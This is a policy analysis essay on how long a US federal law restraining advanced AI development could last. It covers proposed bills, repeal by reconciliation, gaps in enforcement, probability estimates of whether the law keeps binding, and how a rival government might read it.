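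A simple majority might be able to repeal an AI ban the way one opened the Arctic refuge to drilling. The 2017 tax law lifted the prohibition there by ordering the government to sell oil leases, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to raise about $1 billion. Opponents of an AI ban might try to replace it with an auction of training permits. The comparison is imperfect because the government owned the land it leased in Alaska, while a training permit is mainly permission to do what the law forbids. Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, would probably call the revenue incidental, but a large enough sum would make that harder.

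Civil fines are much more exposed to repeal by simple majority. Fuel-economy law still requires carmakers to meet its standards, but the 2025 law set the maximum fine for missing them at $0.00, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains. That change and the 2017 change to the insurance penalty are two clear precedents. It is less clear why these changes passed when the higher fine for disclosing tax information did not. One likely reason is that the government actually collected money from both penalties. Some carmakers chose to pay rather than build more efficient vehicles, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. If revenue is the reason, an AI fine that developers treated as a business expense would be easier to abolish than one so large that nobody ever risked it.

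Abolishing a competitor's right to sue a developer for damages would very likely need 60 votes, because the money would never reach the Treasury.

Congress could also cut license fees to zero, though the license requirement would remain. Silencer buyers no longer pay the $200 tax but still have to register (AmmoLand's *Reconciliation Bill Passes Making Tax Stamps for SBRs, SBS, & Suppressors $0*, 2025). Gun groups then sued, arguing that registration was based on Congress's power to tax and had no constitutional basis without a tax (Smoking Gun's *Congress Cuts Taxes on Silencers and Short Barreled Firearms*). Texas and other states had made a similar argument against the whole Affordable Care Act after the insurance penalty fell to zero, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2021 because they lacked standing. An AI law could reduce this risk by stating that licensing rests on Congress's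 power to regulate commerce, whatever the fee.

A simple majority can cut the regulator's funding, but probably can't eliminate it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap that was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Senate Republicans proposed cutting the cap to zero, which MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advised would need 60 votes, and then proposed 6.5 percent, according to Orrick's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects Senate's 0 percent proposal on CFPB funding* (2025). The 6.5 percent cap became law. MacDonough also objected to abolishing the board that oversees company auditors (Bloomberg Government's *GOP Plan to Ax US Audit Board Fails With Senate Parliamentarian* (2025)). She seems to allow cuts that leave an agency able to function and reject those that would effectively close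 it, but nobody outside her office knows how deep a cut she would allow, and one of 80 percent might pass.

Congress could fund the AI regulator through annual spending bills instead of permanently. Reconciliation normally deals with permanent spending, so a hostile majority would find it harder to cut annual funding that way. But supporters would have to win the appropriation again every year, and a House majority could block it without the Senate or the president. Permanent funding is the better choice for an agency likely to face opposition, even though 51 senators could cut it through reconciliation.

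The regulator's rules face the most immediate danger. Reconciliation is a poor way to repeal them. The American Prospect (2025) reports that a provision repealing vehicle-emissions standards was dropped from the 2025 bill after a review by the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. But the Congressional Review Act would allow a new president and Congress to cancel any testing rule from the previous administration's last months. The regulator could avoid this by finishing its main rules well before the summer of an election year. It would also have to send Congress every rule and guidance document promptly, because the 60-day review period doesn't begin until Congress receives them. In 2018 Congress canceled five-year-old guidance on car loans that the consumer bureau had never submitted.

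After the California votes, Congress might be able to use the Congressional Review Act to overturn even individual licensing decisions. A new administration could send Congress an old decision to refuse a license and call it a rule. The Act does not let Congress cancel a statute, however, so a testing requirement or computing threshold that Congress wrote into the law itself would need an ordinary repeal. A new president's appointees could also rewrite the older rules, though that takes months and courts can review the result.

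If one party won the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2028, it could eliminate the law's fines and fees, halve the regulator's budget and overturn recent testing rules by the end of 2029 without needing 60 Senate votes. Training a large model without a license would still be a crime, but enforcement would depend on prosecutors' willingness to bring cases.

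## How long a federal AI restraint could be expected to last

Members of Congress proposed many bills on advanced AI in 2026, ranging from safety reporting requirements to a permanent ban on superintelligence. None of the main ones had passed by early December, so their supporters will probably have to reintroduce them in January. The incoming Democratic majority wants to act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). How long a restraint would last depends on which of these bills Congress passed and how.

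### The main proposals

The strictest proposal is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place, according to the September 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

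Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 after working on it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would not require a license to build a model. Developers would have more duties as they grew, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
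- If the company also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, it would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- With revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, it would also have to hire a private organization, licensed for the purpose, to judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

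Trahan proposed revisions in November, so a reintroduced version may differ from the July text.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released it on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but states could add stronger ones.

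| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (announcement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports and transparency |
| Enforcer | A new cabinet-level agency | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Not named |
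| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation is willful | Civil penalties of unstated size |
| Emergency powers | The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence | The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | Authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger |
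| Expiry | None for the ban; the pause ends once the regulator has rules | None listed | None mentioned |

A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have been much easier to end. Its core duties would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the same time limit for the draft's restrictions on state AI laws.

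The Senate has no comparable bill with agreed text. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, tried to negotiate one. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that the talks had stalled and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In October, the committee's top Democrat published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally become chair in January, which gives her less reason to settle for Cruz's terms.

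Even a narrow AI bill met resistance in the Senate. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but developers would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He wanted Congress to understand the technology first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

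One objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent, so this is weak evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted, but it shows that AI divides Republicans. Democrats disagree too. Some want a bipartisan compromise and others want sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

The House has moved slightly further. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee there but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A kill-switch bill from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has maximum fines twice as high as the FRONTIER Act's. Under it, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

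### What a reluctant administration could do with them

The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general enforce most of its duties. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), written for the June draft, explains that with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." This improves on the TikTok law, which only the US attorney general could enforce. But the July bill still leaves several gaps (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

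If the US attorney general sues a developer, the states can't start their own cases over the same violations, and courts must pause any already under way. The states can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it and agree to a small penalty in a binding judgment, which would block the states' cases.

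The largest developers would have up to a year to hire an outside verifier, starting when the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to take the work. If the department never licensed one, the duty would never begin. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary to take charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this position. That line doesn't set a term of office or protect the official from dismissal.

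Emergency orders depend entirely on the administration. Only the commerce secretary could issue one, only the US attorney general could enforce it, and it would lapse unless the secretary made a new finding every 90 days. The bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to this section. This express-reference clause protects developers from restrictions but does not protect the restrictions from repeal.

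Weak enforcement of the FRONTIER Act could leave the public less protected than it would be with no federal law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and its drafters aimed this clause at state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clause would stay in force for as long as the statute did, whether or not anyone enforced the federal duties. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in force.

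The Sanders-Casar bill has a different weakness, because its pause would end once the new agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a director who agreed, issue lenient rules within months and declare the condition met. The moratorium in Sanders's data center bill would be harder to end, because only Congress could lift it. But if a president refused to set up the agency, the Sanders-Casar pause would legally stay in force, and developers would then want the agency staffed.

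The two bills also differ in what a simple Senate majority could remove through budget reconciliation. The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on civil fines, which a reconciliation bill might be able to cut to zero. The Sanders-Casar bill relies heavily on prison terms, which are much harder to remove that way. The FRONTIER Act has prison terms only for willful violations of emergency orders.

### Three routes to enactment

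Before January 2029, supporters could try for a bipartisan law that President Trump signs, or one that Congress passes over his veto. After that, a party that held the presidency and both chambers could also end the filibuster and pass a restraint without the other party's votes.

The party-line law would need the fewest votes to pass. It would also be the easiest to repeal, because its opponents would also need only 51 votes once they won the same offices. The table assumes that each law passes with the minimum number of senators, that all of them support it, and that a later president and vice president want repeal.

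| Route | Senators needed to pass | Supporters it can lose if the 60-vote threshold survives | Supporters it can lose if the threshold is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-line law after the filibuster ends | 51 | Does not apply | 0 |
| Bipartisan law with the president's signature | 60 | 19 | 9 |
| Law passed over a veto | 67 | 26 | 16 |

The last column matters because a later majority could abolish the threshold after the law passed. A restraint that began with 67 Senate supporters would still have some protection, but one that began with 51 could be repealed after its supporters lost a single seat. In the House, a law passed over a veto could lose 72 of its 290 supporters and still have enough votes to block repeal.

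These numbers leave out how each route would affect the law's content. To get Trump's signature, supporters would probably have to accept something closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a ban, since his order on AI relies on voluntary oversight. A law passed over his veto could be somewhat stricter, but it would still need many Republican votes in both chambers, and Trump would control its enforcement until January 2029 after having tried to stop it. Only the party-line route offers much chance of a strict law, and the other party would be organized against that law from its first day.

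A party-line law can still last if its supporters defend it. The Affordable Care Act passed without a Republican vote and survived the repeal attempt of 2017. Fewer people would notice losing an AI restraint, but it does have organized advocates. In September 2026 a coalition sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for an AI law, including binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Signers of the letter, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), include Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. A coalition like this would be more useful if both parties had voted for the law, because it could then press members of each to keep their word.

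### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation can show which of these dangers matters most. It uses four inputs for each four-year presidential term:

- *h* is the chance that the president is unwilling to enforce the law.
- *u* is the chance that the president is unwilling and also has a Congress that supports repeal. It is part of *h*.
- *v* is the chance that they succeed in repealing the law, given that both want to.
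- *n* is the chance that an unwilling president stops enforcing a law that Congress has not repealed.

Congress repeals the law with probability *uv*. If there is an unwilling president but no repeal, which has probability *h* − *uv*, the law stops binding with probability *n*. The chance that it keeps binding through the term is therefore:

1 − [*uv* + (*h* − *uv*)*n*]

Suppose *h* is 0.5, *u* is 0.3 and *n* is 0.4. Let *v* be 0.1 if the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't. With the threshold, the probability of repeal is 0.03 and the probability of non-enforcement is 0.47 × 0.4, or about 0.19. The probability that the law keeps binding is therefore 0.78.

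| | Binding after one term | Binding after two terms | On the books after two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold survives (*v* = 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Threshold is gone (*v* = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

All of these inputs are guesses. The evidence for *n* is especially thin, because presidents have rarely refused openly to enforce a major law against companies. As a rough check, the yearly rates that Berry, Burden and Howell found for young federal programs imply a 15 to 19 percent chance of termination or substantial change over four years. The estimate here is higher, at 22 percent, but it includes non-enforcement, which their study did not measure.

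The last two columns show that, with the threshold in place, the law would almost certainly still be on the books after eight years, but there is a 39 percent chance that it would have stopped binding at some point. Making repeal impossible would raise the chance of the law binding through one term only from 78 to 80 percent, because most presidents who could get it repealed could also ignore it.

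The next table shows how the results change with other inputs. Each cell gives the chance that the law is still binding after one term and after two.

| Inputs | Threshold survives | Threshold is gone |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| Non-enforcement half as likely (*n* = 0.2) | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Non-enforcement more likely (*n* = 0.6) | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.64, 0.41 |
| Fewer unwilling presidents (*h* = 0.3, *u* = 0.2) | 0.87, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.67 |
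| Hostile Congresses more likely (*u* = 0.4) | 0.78, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.46 |

On these numbers, halving the risk of non-enforcement would make up for the loss of the filibuster. Supporters have much more influence over that risk than over Senate procedure. For example, they can write the bill to let competitors sue and to close the gaps in the FRONTIER Act's provisions on state lawsuits. The last row may be more realistic than the original inputs, because each of the last six presidents to take office began with his party controlling both chambers, though twice only through the vice president's vote.

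The two-term figures are correct only if what happens in one term has no effect on the next, which is unlikely. A president often serves two terms, and one who enforced the law in the first would probably enforce it in the second. If both terms always had the same outcome, the two-term figure would equal the one-term figure, 0.78. The true figure is probably between 0.61 and 0.78.

The formula also omits policy drift. If there were a one-in-ten chance each term that technology made the law ineffective, the first pair of figures would fall from 0.78 and 0.61 to about 0.70 and 0.50. And the formula treats the end of enforcement as permanent, although a later president could resume it, which is the main practical value of keeping an unenforced law on the books.

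On all three routes, how long a restraint binds depends heavily on who is president when it begins. Suppose Congress passed a restraint over Trump's veto in 2027, and there was a 40 percent chance that he would not enforce it. The chance that it would bind until January 2033 would be 0.6 × 0.78, or about 0.47. If he had signed the law and there was only a 10 percent chance that he would abandon it, the figure would be 0.70. A party-line law passed in early 2029 would have a supportive president for its first four years, after which the 0.71 in the first table would apply. It would be the easiest of the three to repeal, but it might bind for longer than a law passed over a veto.

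### What a rival government could infer

Chinese officials deciding whether to slow their country's AI programs in return for an American restraint would have to make a similar estimate with less information. Political scientists disagree with the common assumption that elections make democracies unreliable partners. Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies are unusually good at keeping agreements. In his account, their open politics let foreigners see trouble coming, power passes from one leader to the next in an orderly way, and voters may punish leaders who break promises.

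Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a legislature's involvement makes a promise to other countries more credible, because its votes show how much support the promise has at home and because legislators who have approved a policy are more likely to help carry it out. By this reasoning, a foreign government should trust an AI statute more than a president's promise, and should look at who voted for it. A signed law with wide support in both parties would be the best signal. A law passed over a veto would show that Congress strongly supported it but that the president did not want to carry it out.

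The 2026 talks between the United States and China produced much less than a statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Chinese officials have little reason to expect an unwritten understanding to outlast Trump's presidency.

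But Martin's argument works better for promises that a president needs Congress to carry out, such as spending, than for promises that Congress needs a president to enforce. Chinese officials saw the difference with the TikTok law, which targeted a Chinese company and passed by huge majorities. They would reasonably judge an AI restraint more by what American prosecutors and developers did than by the vote count.

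The FRONTIER Act would make some of that visible. Developers would have to publish audit reports, and the commerce secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, although both could remove sensitive details. A foreign government could not rule out a secret training run from these documents, so it would probably want inspections or intelligence of its own.

A rival doesn't need to believe that an American law will last for decades. It could slow its AI development for a year at a time and speed up again if the United States did. If the risk is spread evenly, a 0.78 chance that the law lasts four years means about a 0.94 chance that it survives each year. In practice, much of the risk comes just after a new president takes office, and the rival could prepare for that date. This works only if a country that resumed first would gain little before the other noticed. If a few months' lead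 could be decisive, even a 6 percent annual risk might be too high for either side.

### A three-year pause and a permanent ban

A three-year pause needs much less protection than a permanent ban, and its starting date may matter more than how it passed. If Congress enacted one in July 2027, it would run until July 2030, and the president who took office in January 2029 could stop enforcing it halfway through. If a new president signed one in March 2029, it would end in March 2032, before the next inauguration. Even if opponents won Congress in 2030, they would need two thirds of both chambers to repeal it over that president's veto.

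A party-line law would therefore suit a short pause well. The law would be easy to repeal under a hostile president, but the pause would end before one could take office, unless the sitting president died or resigned. Companies could wait for the pause to end, but that would do little harm if its supporters needed only three years.

A permanent ban would have to survive every later president. If the conditions in the first table held for twenty years, the ban would have about a 29% chance of binding throughout if the threshold survived, and about 18% if it didn't. The chance would fall below one half after about eleven years with the threshold and eight without it. These estimates would be too low if the public came to accept the ban as it accepts drug testing, and too high if building superintelligence kept getting cheaper.

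A gap in enforcement could also be harder to repair under a ban on superintelligence than under an audit requirement. If an administration neglected audits for four years, its successor could start them again. But if a company built a superintelligent system during those years and lost control of it, reviving the ban might achieve nothing. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have less reason than supporters of audits to be reassured that a later president could resume enforcement. They might use the ban's early years, when it is most likely to hold, to seek international agreements and develop ways to detect violations.

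### The case against a lasting restraint

Some people think a durable AI restraint would be harmful because Congress could not easily correct it. Nobody knows which systems will be dangerous in ten years or what the best safeguards will be. Paul's question about prescription software is a small example of how a broad rule might reach products its drafters didn't intend to cover. The Sanders-Casar definition could cause a similar problem, since current models already match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks and a court might decide that the ban covers them.

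American food law shows how long such an error can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban began to cover substances with negligible risk. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators could not exempt pesticide residues from the ban even if the risk was negligible. Congress exempted those residues in 1996, 38 years after the original law.

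A mistaken limit on AI could do much more harm. If advanced models would have sped up the discovery of medical treatments, people would die waiting for them, and a later repeal could not undo those deaths. A rival that did not slow down might gain a military lead that the United States could not close. The harder a restraint is to lift, the weaker its supporters' common argument that it is the cautious choice because Congress can lift it later.

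Some advocates of strict regulation also have reason to fear durable laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later. If a weak law displaced state rules, the obstacles to repealing it could also keep Congress from strengthening it, which would work against safety.

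Whether durability is worth having depends partly on why later Congresses would want to repeal the law. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a restraint is a mistake. If repeal is easy, Congress repeals a mistaken restraint with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.4. If repeal is hard, those probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Making repeal hard therefore has a 0.21 chance (0.7 × 0.3) of preventing the repeal of a sound restraint and a 0.12 chance (0.3 × 0.4) of preventing the repeal of a mistaken one. With these numbers, durability is worthwhile unless keeping a mistaken restraint does at least 1.75 times as much harm as losing a sound one.

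People who expect a catastrophe without a restraint will think that losing a good one is far worse than keeping a bad one. People who think the danger is remote will put the chance that the restraint is a mistake well above 30 percent, which reverses the result. Research on past repeals gives the first group some support, because Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws for working badly. If repeals mostly follow changes in party control, making them harder prevents fewer useful corrections than one might fear. But the same finding suggests that Congress would be slow to fix a bad restraint even if repeal were easy.

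Congress could reduce the problem by making the basic requirement durable and the technical details easy to revise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation, which would exempt more models, but could not lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. A better rule would allow changes in both directions, require published evidence for each, and let a court review them. An administration hostile to the law could still misuse that power, so Congress might also limit how far the threshold could rise in a single year.
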